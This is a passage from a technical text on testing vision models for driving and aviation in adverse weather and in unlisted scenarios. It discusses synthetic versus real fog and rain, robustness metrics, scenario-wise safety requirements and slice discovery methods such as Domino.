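Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's steering angle for seed i, $\theta_{t,i}$ is the network's angle for the mutant, and $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's average squared error on the seeds. The tester chooses λ, which sets how much extra error to tolerate. The number of failures depends heavily on this choice:

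| λ | Failures in artificial fog | Failures in artificial rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

With λ at 5, one network, Rambo, caused 4,112 of the 4,448 failures in fog. The tolerance also grows with a network's own error on clear images. Epoch, another network, had an average squared error of 0.10 on the seeds, compared with 0.05 for Rambo, so its tolerance for squared error was twice as large. The counts therefore don't rank the networks fairly.

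Tian and colleagues checked the failures by hand and judged 130 of the 6,339 found across all transformations at that setting to be false alarms. They describe this check as subjective and approximate. The underlying assumption, that rain does not change the correct output, is reasonable for steering, since a bend in the road is just as sharp in rain, but it would be wrong for speed, because a careful driver slows down.

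Retraining Epoch on some of the artificial images reduced its average squared error on foggy images from 0.18 to 0.10. But the foggy test images were made with the same Photoshop filter as those used for retraining, so the network may have learned to handle that filter without improving in real fog.

### Rendering scenes in a simulator

A simulator starts from a description of the scene, so it can add the rain before it draws the image. It stores the distance to every object and can produce exact labels. The tester still has to specify scenes that make sense. Placing a dozen cars at random would leave some sideways across the road and others overlapping.

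Scenic, a programming language from Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, lets the tester describe a whole family of scenes in a few lines. This program is one of the simplest:

```
ego = Car
Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))
```

The first line creates the car that carries the camera. Because the program gives no position, Scenic places the car at a random spot on the road, facing along it. The second line puts another car 20 to 40 metres ahead and up to 10 metres to either side. Each run gives a different scene, so the program defines a probability distribution over scenes.

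The tester can add requirements, for example that the second car must be visible. Scenic draws scenes at random and discards those that break a requirement. The scenes it keeps follow the original distribution, restricted to scenes that meet every requirement. If one scene in 200 qualifies, Scenic needs 200 attempts on average to find one. In the experiments, every reasonable program needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds.

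Fremont and colleagues used the video game Grand Theft Auto V to turn scenes into images. Their programs could choose from 13 models of car and 14 kinds of weather. They generated 1,000 images for each number of cars from one to four, trained an object detector called SqueezeDet on all 4,000, and tested it on new images from the same programs. They then fixed the time and weather to make two specialised test sets:

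| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Sunny noon | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Rainy midnight | 72.8% | 92.8% |

A detector's precision is the share of its boxes that match a real car, and its recall is the share of real cars it finds. At rainy midnight the detector found nearly as large a share of the cars as at sunny noon, but it drew many more boxes where there was no car. If the reported percentages were computed over each whole test set, there were about 35 false boxes for every 100 real cars at rainy midnight, compared with 16 at sunny noon.

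The researchers suggest that the training set may have contained too few rainy nights. The experiment can't separate the effect of rain from that of darkness, because both changed at once. Two more test sets, for a rainy noon and a dry midnight, would have shown how much each contributed. All of the images also came from one game, so the table measures how well the detector works in that game's rain.

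A simulator can also vary one part of a scene while keeping the rest fixed. In one image, the detector mistook a single car for three, which gave a precision of 33.3%. Fremont and colleagues changed the scene in several ways and generated 150 variants for each. Varying the car's model and colour raised the precision to 80.3%, while varying the background raised it only to 50.5%, so the car's appearance probably mattered more than its surroundings. Doing the same with real photographs would require parking many different cars in exactly the same place.

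Simulators have their greatest advantage over edited photographs when testing a system that acts, because they can calculate what happens after a car brakes, for example, while a photograph stays the same. Fremont and colleagues simulated an automated car turning right while another car ran a red light. In 2,000 runs on each of two maps, the cars came within five metres of each other about 21% of the time on one map and 17% on the other. The automated car received the positions of other vehicles directly, without a camera, so the test does not show how well it would see in rain.

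*FogDrive* (2026) provides simulated driving data with three calibrated densities of fog. The fog affects the camera and the lidar (a laser distance sensor) but, by design, not the radar. A car that relies on radar in fog would therefore face an easier test than one that relies on its camera. *FogDrive* advises users to confirm any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

### When artificial rain can stand for real rain

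The case for using artificial images as a test of real rain has three premises:

1. The artificial image looks like rain to the model.
2. The correct answer for the image has not changed.
3. Failures on artificial images predict failures in real rain.

Ruck and colleagues tested how realistic artificial weather looks by adding fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 clear-weather images. They compared two libraries of simple filters with four image-editing models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Black Forest Labs. Three AI models that can interpret images evaluated the results. Each compared the original with the edited version and accepted the edit only if the weather was convincing and the rest of the scene was intact. Edits from the best image-editing model were accepted about 3.6 times as often as those from the best filter library. Fog was the easiest condition to add, and night remained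 difficult.

The jury also rejected some real photographs of bad weather, and in most conditions it accepted the leading editors' images at least as often as real ones. But the task was different for real photographs, because the jurors saw only that image and judged only whether the weather was convincing. Two jurors also came from companies whose image editors they were judging. Ruck and colleagues say the method still needs validation against human judgement.

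Even perfect human judgement would not settle the first premise, which concerns how the model under test processes the image. A flaw that people find obvious may not affect a detector's output, and a faint pattern that nobody notices may change it. Ruck and colleagues therefore also measure how close the edited images are to real bad-weather images in the internal representations of two other vision models. Making the same comparison in the internal representation of the detector under test would be more direct.

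*Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) compares generated rainy images with real ones from BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. Its measures include the distance between whole collections of images. This distance can show that artificial rain looks wrong overall, but it may barely change if an editor removes one pedestrian.

### Fog that hides a pedestrian

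The assumption that the correct answer stays the same can fail even when the fog looks perfect. Suppose a clear image shows a pedestrian 60 metres away, and the tester adds fog with a visibility of 50 metres. The formula for fog leaves less than 3% of the pedestrian's contrast. A coat that was 60 brightness levels darker than the fog, out of the 256 in an ordinary image, is now less than two levels darker. In slightly denser fog, rounding the brightness values would erase the difference.

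Now take a second image of the same street without the pedestrian. Once the fog has removed every visible difference, the two mutants are identical:

$$f(x_{\text{pedestrian}}) = f(x_{\text{empty}}).$$

The original labels demand that the detector find a person in one and nobody in the other. No detector can satisfy both.

The missed pedestrian still matters, because a car that drives on at full speed may hit them. But the fault then lies with the car as a whole, which should have slowed down, used another sensor or refused to drive in such fog. A test of the detector should therefore count only people who are still visible in the image, while a test of the whole car should count everyone.

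Confusing these two tests can make artificial fog look harder than real fog. Suppose fog completely hides 20 of 100 pedestrians, and the detector finds 72 of the other 80. In a real foggy image, annotators mark only the people they can see, so the detector scores 90%. In an artificial foggy image, all 100 labels carry over from the clear image, so it scores 72%. The tester can avoid this error by calculating how much contrast each pedestrian retains and reporting a separate detection rate for each level of contrast.

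The jury used by Ruck and colleagues would not catch an edited image whose old label no longer fits, because the jury's instructions allow an edit to hide objects that the weather would naturally hide. This rule is right for judging realism, but it does not check the label.

Other kinds of generated images have similar problems. Riccio and Tonella (2023), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied five programs that create inputs to make image classifiers fail. Automated checkers accepted 84% of the generated inputs as valid and agreed with human assessors 78% of the time. Even valid inputs did not always keep their expected label. A tester who relies on such a checker should still inspect a sample of the failures by eye.

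### Whether failures carry over to real weather

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes, such as noise and simulated weather, often gave little or no robustness to natural changes. However, the natural changes they tested were mostly differences between collections of photographs, not real rain or fog.

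Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made a comparison much closer to the car's camera. They tested models that assign every pixel to a class, such as road or person. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images. The researchers scored them on the real bad-weather images in ACDC, and on Cityscapes images altered by 15 filters from the ImageNet-C benchmark. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed across models:

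| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 filters | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial changes are a reliable substitute when comparing models in general, but not for every kind of weather. Scores on artificial fog have a correlation of 0.349 with scores in real fog, so they account for only about 12% of the variation between models there. The frost filter, which lays a partly transparent picture of frost over the image, did better. The snow filter did best, although its images don't look like real snow to a person. How realistic a filter's images look is therefore a poor guide to whether it predicts failures. None of the 15 filters adds rain, so the study doesn't directly test whether artificial rain is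 a reliable substitute for real rain.

The overall correlation may also overstate how well the filters predict performance in bad weather. A better model tends to do better on everything, so it would score well on both artificial and real images even if the filters had nothing to do with weather. Taori and colleagues dealt with this by checking whether a model did better than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Applying the same correction to the driving models would make the comparison more convincing. But general model quality alone would not explain why the snow filter works so much better than the fog filter.

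Scores in artificial and real rain can also differ even when they are highly correlated. If three detectors score 90%, 80% and 70% in artificial rain but 60%, 50% and 40% in real rain, the correlation is perfect. A tester using only artificial rain would correctly choose the best detector but overestimate its accuracy in real rain by 30 percentage points.

Ruck and colleagues cite earlier work in which von Bernuth and colleagues reconstructed scenes in three dimensions and then added snow and fog. The artificial weather reduced the performance of object detectors about as much as real weather did, which supports using physical models, at least for those two conditions.

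Training experiments provide less direct evidence. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained only on artificial fog did slightly worse in real fog than a detector trained on clear images. The paper suggests that flaws in the artificial fog may be the cause. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) combined simulation with generative models and had more success. Adding its artificial images to real clear-weather ones raised a model's score on ACDC's bad-weather images to 78.57%, with no real bad-weather images in training. The score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged across classes.

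Neither experiment shows whether artificial images make a good test. Training on unrealistic images can still improve a model if it makes the model rely less on fine details that fog would hide, and training on realistic images may bring no improvement if the model already works well in fog.

Failures on artificial images are therefore most useful as guides to further testing. If a detector misses cyclists in artificial fog, the tester can collect real images of cyclists in fog, which takes much less effort than photographing every kind of road user. A test that finds no failures calls for more caution, because a filter that leaves out reflections can't reveal a detector's trouble with them.

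A tester can find out how far to trust a particular filter by using a collection like ACDC that shows the same places in clear and bad weather. Suppose the tester adds fog to the clear images, matching the visibility in the real foggy ones, and counts only visible objects in both sets. If the detector scores 81% in artificial fog and 74% in real fog, the artificial test is about seven points too easy, apart from sampling error and differences in traffic. The tester can allow for that gap in fog of similar density. The gap could be larger in denser fog, and the tester would need more real images to measure it.

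## Comparing a model's performance between scenarios

Testing a model on a separate test set for each scenario produces a list of scores. Macro operational robustness depends on how much these scores differ. But someone choosing between two detectors, or deciding whether a car may drive in snow, usually wants a single number, and there are several ways to get one from the list.

### From a list of scores to one number

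If $T_s$ is the test set for scenario s, and c(x) is again 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the estimated accuracy in the scenario is

$$a_s = \frac{1}{|T_s|}\sum_{x \in T_s} c(x).$$

Suppose that there are k scenarios, that they do not overlap, and that $w_s$ is the share of real use that falls in scenario s. The main candidates for a summary are then

$$\text{unweighted mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_s a_s, \qquad \text{weighted mean} = \sum_s w_s a_s,$$

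$$\text{minimum} = \min_s a_s, \qquad \text{gap}_s = a_b - a_s ,$$

where b is a baseline scenario, usually normal conditions. The shares $w_s$ make up the operational profile. John Musa, a software reliability engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, popularised operational profiles in the early 1990s as a way to concentrate testing on what users do most.

Take a detector with these results:

| Weather | Share of use | Accuracy | Gap from dry | Errors in 10,000 images of normal use |
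|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 97% | | 270 |
| Rain | 8% | 85% | 12 points | 120 |
| Snow | 2% | 60% | 37 points | 80 |

The weighted mean is 95.3%, the unweighted mean is 80.7%, and the minimum is 60%.

The weighted mean predicts the total number of errors, here 470 in 10,000 images, so it suits a company choosing a detector for a fleet with this profile. If errors in snow are more dangerous, the weighted mean can lead engineers to work on the wrong problem, because raising accuracy in dry weather by one point adds 0.9 points to the mean, while raising accuracy in snow by 20 points adds only 0.4.

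The weighted mean also requires a profile. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, list reasons why testers often don't have one. A new product has no users yet, different users do different things, and patterns of use change over time.

The unweighted mean needs no profile, so it suits a public benchmark whose users have different profiles. However, it depends on how finely the conditions are divided. Suppose the detector scores 70% in light snow and 50% in heavy snow, each of which makes up 1% of use. Splitting snow into these two scenarios lowers the unweighted mean from 80.7% to 75.5% but leaves the weighted mean at 95.3%.

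The minimum is useful for deciding whether to allow the system in every scenario on the list. If the maker requires at least 80% in all weather, this detector fails because of snow, and the maker can improve it or exclude snow from the operational design domain. But the minimum is a poor way to choose between detectors, since one that scores 61% in all weather would rank above this one.

The gap between a model's scores in different scenarios is the most direct measure of macro robustness, and it helps engineers decide which condition to investigate. It should always be reported with the baseline score, because a detector that scores only 60% in every scenario has no gap.

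### How precise the scores are

If the snow score comes from 200 images, its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.068,$$

or about 7 points either way. An error of that size in the snow score would change the weighted mean by only 0.14 points, but it would change the unweighted mean by 2.3 points and the minimum by the full 7.

Getting 200 snow images from a random sample of normal use would take about 10,000 images. A tester who can afford only 600 has to choose between a random sample and an equal number for each kind of weather:

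| | Random sample of 600 | 200 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Snow images | about 12 | 200 |
| Margin of error, snow | about 28 points | 7 points |
| Margin of error, weighted mean | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |

Using the same number of test inputs for each scenario makes the snow score four times as precise and the weighted mean slightly less precise. This is usually worthwhile for comparing scenarios.

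### Dividing by a baseline model

Paul and colleagues found that researchers rarely combine scores from different scenarios into an overall measure of operational robustness. The one exception they identify is Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 benchmark ImageNet-C, which tests image classifiers on 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, each at five levels of severity.

Let $E^M_{i,c}$ be the error rate of model M on corruption c at severity i. The mean corruption error compares this with the error rate of a baseline model B:

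$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} E^M_{i,c}}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} E^B_{i,c}} .$$

C is the set of corruptions, and the baseline is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A result of 0.6 means that the model's error rate is on average 60% of AlexNet's. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. Without this step, the most damaging corruptions would account for most of the errors and therefore most of the differences between models.

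However, the division also gives each corruption a weight that has nothing to do with how often it occurs. In this invented example with two corruptions, the baseline makes four times as many errors in fog as in bright light:

| | Error in fog | Error in bright light | Mean error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 20% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Model P | 40% | 16% | 28% | 0.65 |
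| Model Q | 56% | 8% | 32% | 0.55 |

Model P makes fewer errors on average, but Model Q has the better mean corruption error. One percentage point of error in bright light counts as much as four points in fog only because the baseline has a lower error rate in bright light than in fog. If the baseline had the same error rate in both conditions, Model P would have the better score.

The ratio also leaves out the absolute error rate. Model Q gets more than half of the foggy images wrong, even though its ratio of 0.7 may look acceptable. Adding up the error rates at the five severity levels also hides how they vary with severity. A model with an error rate of 10% at four levels and 90% at the highest has the same total as a model with 26% at every level, but only the first fails on most images in dense fog.

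Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed a relative version, which subtracts each model's error rate on clean images before dividing. This compares the model's gap with the baseline's gap. Like any measure based on gaps, it can favor a model that makes more errors in both scenarios. For example, a classifier whose error rate rises from 50% to 52% gets a better relative score than one whose error rate rises from 10% to 20%.

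### Finding weak scenarios and retraining on them

A student team at Oxford Brookes University built a self-driving racing car that steers between traffic cones. Blue and yellow cones mark the sides of the track, and orange cones mark places such as the finish line. In *A Scenario-Based Functional Testing Approach to Improving DNN Performance*, Zhu, Tran and colleagues (2023) looked for the conditions in which the car's cone detector did badly and retrained the detector for those conditions.

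The detector was trained on 644 images. On 100 test images, its mean average precision (mAP), a score that combines precision and recall, was 90.13%. Many of its errors occurred in poor light or bad weather. The researchers therefore defined seven scenarios in which they suspected the detector was weak, and used datamorphisms to make 100 mutants for each. They removed the label of any cone that a person could no longer recognise. The detector's mAP on the 700 mutants was 87.91%.

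The researchers then continued training the existing detector on a random tenth of the original training images, with the effects added, and another random tenth left unaltered. The unaltered images were there to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at what it learned before. The scores changed as follows:

| Scenario | Change in mAP (points) |
|---|---|
| Bright light | +6.74 |
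| Fog | +1.97 |
| Rain | +1.86 |
| Lens flare | +1.39 |
| Darkness | +0.63 |
| Water on the lens | −0.28 |
| Blur from speed | −1.01 |

The overall gain was 1.6 points, which matches the unweighted mean of the seven changes. Bright light accounted for about 60% of it, and the average gain in the other six scenarios was only 0.8 points. With 100 images per scenario, the small changes could be due to chance. As in the DeepTest study, the same software produced the effects for both retraining and testing.

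When Zhu and colleagues examined the remaining errors, they noticed that the detector often missed orange cones. They confirmed this by scoring each colour separately, and the score for orange was only 50.05%. Only 65 of the 4,738 cones in the training images were orange. A breakdown by weather could not identify the cause, because the problem was the colour of the cones.

The researchers wrote a program that recoloured blue cones orange and tried adding different numbers of these images to the training data. The best version of the model scored 65.84% on orange cones and did better than a version trained on 145 new photographs of real orange cones, but the researchers picked it using the same images they used to calculate its final score, so this figure is probably a little too high.

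### When a pooled score misrepresents the whole system

TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing, helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided a set of TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. With headings sorted into three classes, TaxiNet was right on 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

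These scores do not measure how often the aircraft would leave the taxiway, because several wrong estimates in a row may be serious even if one alone may do no harm. The researchers therefore modelled the aircraft's movement as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A state combines one of five positions with one of three headings. For each state, they used the test images to calculate how often TaxiNet reports each position and heading, and the steering program responds to that report. A run ends in an error if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or points more than 35 degrees away from it.

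Each scenario lasts 20 time steps. The table shows the worst-case probability of an error over two scenarios in a row, if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting near the line and roughly parallel to it:

| Light | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 30.7% |

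The pooled model samples bright or dark at random at every time step, in the same proportions as the images, but real light does not change at random from moment to moment. The model's result is therefore about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark night.

The order matters because the aircraft starts the next scenario wherever the previous one left it. For each scenario, let the vector b contain the probability of an error from each starting state, and let the matrix A contain the probabilities of finishing in each of the other states. The error probabilities for scenario 1 followed by scenario 2 are

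$$b_1 + A_1 b_2 .$$

In an example from Watson and colleagues, a system starts in a state where one run of a scenario has a 20% chance of an error, a 60% chance of finishing in the same state, and a 20% chance of finishing in another state, where the chance of an error is 10%. The chance of an error over two runs is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 34%.

Because nobody can list every order in which light might change, the researchers also prove an upper limit on the error probability that holds for any order. If each scenario has an error probability of at most ε and leaves the system in a condition where the same limit applies again, k scenarios have a total error probability of at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. For TaxiNet in any mix of light and dark, they could prove this with ε = 0.306, which allows an error probability of 97% after ten scenarios and is therefore too loose to be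 useful. They also warn that their model of the aircraft is simplified and that the absolute probabilities should be treated with caution.

### Does dividing the input space find more failures?

Software testers debated the merits of partition testing and random testing long before they tested neural networks. In partition testing, the tester divides the input space into non-overlapping subdomains and takes tests from each. In random testing, the tester draws the same number of tests from the whole space. In 1978 Thayer and colleagues recommended random testing for a program's final tests, but a year later Glenford Myers called it probably the poorest method available.

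Duran and Ntafos (1984) compared partition testing with random testing in simulations and experiments. Partition testing was only slightly better at finding failures, so random testing could find more for the same money if dividing the input space was expensive. Hamlet and Taylor varied the assumptions in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990) and got similar results. Weyuker and Jeng then examined mathematically when each method works better in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (1991).

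Let θ be the share of all inputs that cause a failure, $\theta_i$ the share in subdomain i, and $n_i$ the number of tests there, out of n in total. If every input is equally likely, the chances of finding at least one failure are

$$P_{\text{random}} = 1-(1-\theta)^n, \qquad P_{\text{partition}} = 1-\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i}.$$

Suppose a program has 10,000 possible inputs and fails on 100 of them. The tester can run 20 tests and has divided the inputs into a small subdomain of 1,000 and a large one of 9,000. The chance of finding a failure depends on where the 100 failing inputs are:

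| Location of the failing inputs | Random | 2 small, 18 large | 10 small, 10 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the small subdomain | 18.2% | 19.0% | 65.1% |
| All in the large subdomain | 18.2% | 18.2% | 10.6% |

Taking half of the tests from the small subdomain works well if the failures are there, but it does worse than random testing if they are elsewhere.

Splitting the tests in proportion to size, as in the middle column, is never worse than random testing. Weyuker and Jeng proved this for subdomains of equal size, and Chan, Chen and colleagues (1995), in *Practical Considerations In Using Partition Testing*, report that Chen and Yu extended it to subdomains of any size. The reason is that the logarithm curves downwards. If $d_i/d$ is the share of inputs in subdomain i, then

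$$\sum_i \frac{d_i}{d}\ln(1-\theta_i) \le \ln(1-\theta),$$

so the chance of missing every failure is never higher than with random testing. But the table shows that the advantage can be tiny.

Partition testing is therefore the better choice when the tester has good reason to suspect a particular subdomain and tests it heavily. Hamlet and Taylor agree, and add that it is the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to appear in a random sample. Random testing is better when nobody knows where the failures are and dividing the space takes a lot of work, or when the aim is to estimate how reliable the program will be in use, which requires tests that resemble that use. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, a 1998 Bell Labs paper, defends partition testing and argues that some of the earlier conclusions about its inefficiency are wrong.

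Much of this debate concerned the chance of finding at least one failure, which matters less for learned models. A detector with an error rate of 4.7% will almost certainly fail at least once on 100 random images, so a tester learns little from seeing it fail. Dividing the input space is worthwhile even if it reveals no additional failures, because the tester needs to know how often the detector fails and under which conditions.

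A detector usually fails on only some of the images in a scenario, so one image cannot represent the whole scenario in the way testers once hoped one test could represent a whole subdomain. Hamlet and Taylor's distinction between looking for failures and estimating reliability still applies. A tester who collects extra snow images will find more failures in snow, but has to weight each scenario's score by its frequency in the operational profile before predicting accuracy in normal use.

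### Deriving a required score from a safety target

Whether 60% accuracy in snow is too low depends on what happens after the detector makes a mistake. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive a requirement for a model from a safety target for an aircraft. In its example, a system uses a camera to detect no-entry signs while the aircraft is taxiing and warns the crew when it detects one.

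The safety analysis allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the model fails on seven or more. If p is the probability of failing on one image and the images are independent, the requirement is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i} < 0.0002 .$$

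This holds for p up to about 12.4%. Pai sets the limit at 10% to leave a margin, so the model must detect the sign in at least 90% of images. The calculation covers only missed signs, so a model that reported a sign in every image would pass. A complete requirement also needs a limit on false alarms.

Pai acknowledges that the assumption of independence is also wrong for video, because consecutive images are very similar. A snow-covered lens, for example, could make the model fail on all 12 images. If failures always coincided like this, a failure rate of 10% per image would mean missing one sign in ten. Pai therefore uses the assumption only to set the requirement, and says that the final tests must use realistic sequences of images.

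Pai derives one requirement for the whole operational design domain, but the same method can produce one for each scenario. Suppose the weather does not change during a taxi operation and the images are independent within each kind of weather (the failure rates are invented):

| Weather | Share of operations | Failures per image | Missed signs per million operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 5% | 0.5 |
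| Rain | 8% | 10% | 50 |
| Snow | 2% | 20% | 3,900 |

Averaged over all operations, the system misses about 83 signs per million, well within the limit of 200, but in snow its rate is almost 20 times the limit. Using the average failure rate per image, 5.7%, in the formula would make this problem even harder to notice. The formula would predict only 1.2 missed signs per million, about 70 times too few, because most missed signs occur in the weather where the model fails often.

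Let q be the overall limit and $q_s$ the limit for scenario s. The overall target requires only that

$$\sum_s w_s q_s \le q .$$

This would permit the system to miss one sign in a hundred in snow if it missed none in other weather. Applying the same limit of 200 per million to every scenario is stricter. The model may then fail on at most 12.4% of images in each kind of weather, so it has to improve in snow or the aircraft must not rely on it there. The stricter rule seems better for a safety system, since good performance on dry days does not protect a crew taxiing in snow. It also ensures that the system still meets the overall target if the aircraft moves to a snowier airport.

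### What finer division costs

Each required score needs enough images to check it. Pai uses a formula that works for any distribution of inputs. To be 99.9% sure that the measured failure rate is within 1.2 points of the true one, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2 \times 0.012^2}\ln\frac{2}{0.001} \approx 26{,}400$$

independent images. Three kinds of weather would need about 79,000, and the 108 combinations of weather, light, road and traffic would need 2.85 million. The formula is cautious, as Pai points out. If the failure rate is around 10%, the usual normal approximation gives about 6,800 images per scenario. But if snow makes up only 2% of use, finding 6,800 snow images in a random sample would still take about 340,000 images.

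Finer division also causes more false alarms. Suppose a detector's true accuracy is 90% in each of the 108 combinations, and the tester flags any combination that scores significantly below 90%, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. On average, the tester will flag about five combinations even though none is worse than the rest. Looking only at the lowest score has the same problem. If true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 scenarios and the tester uses 200 images per scenario, the lowest score will average about 86%.

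The tester can demand stronger evidence before flagging a combination, but this takes more images. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 90% to 85%, the tester needs about 250 images per combination if a 5% risk of a false alarm is acceptable for each one. Limiting the risk of any false alarm across all 108 combinations to 5% raises this to about 670 images per combination.

Retesting only the flagged combinations usually takes less work. The racing-car researchers similarly treated weak scenarios as suspicions and tested them further before retraining. If the tester collects new images for the five or so false alarms and applies the same 5% test again, about 0.3 will remain on average. The images need to be new because a combination that scored badly by chance would score just as badly on the same images.

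## Finding scenarios that the list leaves out

A detector can do well in every scenario on a tester's list and still fail in one that nobody listed. Testing it on more images of the listed scenarios won't reveal that failure. The kinds of scenario a list is likely to miss depend on where the list came from.

### Where scenario lists come from

Paul and colleagues distinguish three kinds of methods for finding scenarios. Functional methods start from the system's requirements and knowledge of its domain. Fault-based methods start from things that could go wrong in the system or its surroundings. Error-based methods start from inputs on which the model failed.

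Functional lists miss whatever their authors don't know about or don't think of. British driving experts would list rain and fog but might forget wildfire smoke. They would also struggle to list features that affect a model but people hardly notice, such as the noise pattern of one brand of camera.

Engineers can make a fault-based list systematic by using guide words. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes CV-HAZOP, a method that combines each property of a vision system and its surroundings with words such as "more". For example, combining "light source intensity" with "more" leads engineers to consider overexposed objects. Going through all the combinations reveals hazards that people might otherwise miss. But some difficult inputs, such as a pedestrian in a carnival costume on a clear day, involve no fault.

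Error-based lists can include conditions that nobody expected, but only if the test set contains them. A test set without snowy images produces no errors in snow. If a test set has three snowy images and the model fails on two, an engineer reading through hundreds of errors may not notice that those two both show snow.

Sahu and Carlan tested a model that marks railway tracks in images, using a list of labels for weather, lighting and objects. The images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When the researchers added artificial fog to the test images, the model's score, an average overlap between predicted and true areas, fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. The drop in real fog could be larger or smaller. The coverage figure could not have revealed this weakness because fog was not among the labels.

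### Hidden groups in medical images

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) was an early warning about unlisted groups. They use "hidden stratification" to mean that a class such as "lung cancer" contains subsets that nobody has labelled, and that a model may do much worse on some of them.

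Their clearest example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain, a tube visible on X-rays. The researchers tested an existing model trained on a public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. He then labelled each pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not.

The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

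| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall score should be about 0.91 if all three scores used the same X-rays without pneumothorax. The reported overall score doesn't quite match this, but the discrepancy is much smaller than the gap between the two subsets. The gap is dangerous because the model did worse on patients without a drain. They most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, whereas patients with a drain are already receiving treatment.

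Experts can also label subsets before looking at the model's errors. On hip X-rays, this showed that a model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Labelling takes a lot of expert time and covers only the subsets the experts thought of.

The researchers also tried a simple clustering method that groups X-rays by the model's internal representation of them. For pneumothorax, only 17% of the X-rays in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. A doctor comparing the two groups would probably have noticed the drains. On X-rays of bones and joints, the method barely separated out degenerative joint disease, which made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group. Yet the model performed much worse on this disease, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.91 overall.

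### Automatic slice discovery

A slice on which a model often fails is most useful to a tester if its members have something in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that looks for such slices in three steps.

Domino first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar images get similar numbers. For ordinary photographs it uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP also produces embeddings for text, and the embedding of a photograph of a snowy street is close to that of the words "snowy street".

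Domino then divides the images into groups. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of image i, $y_i$ its correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ the tested model's answer. The program looks for groups j that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i \mid j)\,P(y_i \mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid j)^{\gamma} .$$

In Domino, a group fits well if its images look alike, have the same correct label and receive the same answer from the model. The tester chooses γ, the weight given to the labels and answers. When γ is zero, Domino groups images by appearance alone. Higher values favour groups with one kind of error, such as images of empty sky in which the model reports a bird.

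In the last step, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. For a group of cars in snow, this removes most of what all cars share and leaves something closer to "snow". Domino then picks the best match from a list of thousands of phrases.

Normally nobody knows which groups of inputs a model handles poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known weak groups. For example, they made one kind of image rare in the training data or gave some of its images wrong labels. Their method, Domino, found 36% of the known groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On ordinary photographs, it ranked the group's correct name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on how the researchers created the weakness.

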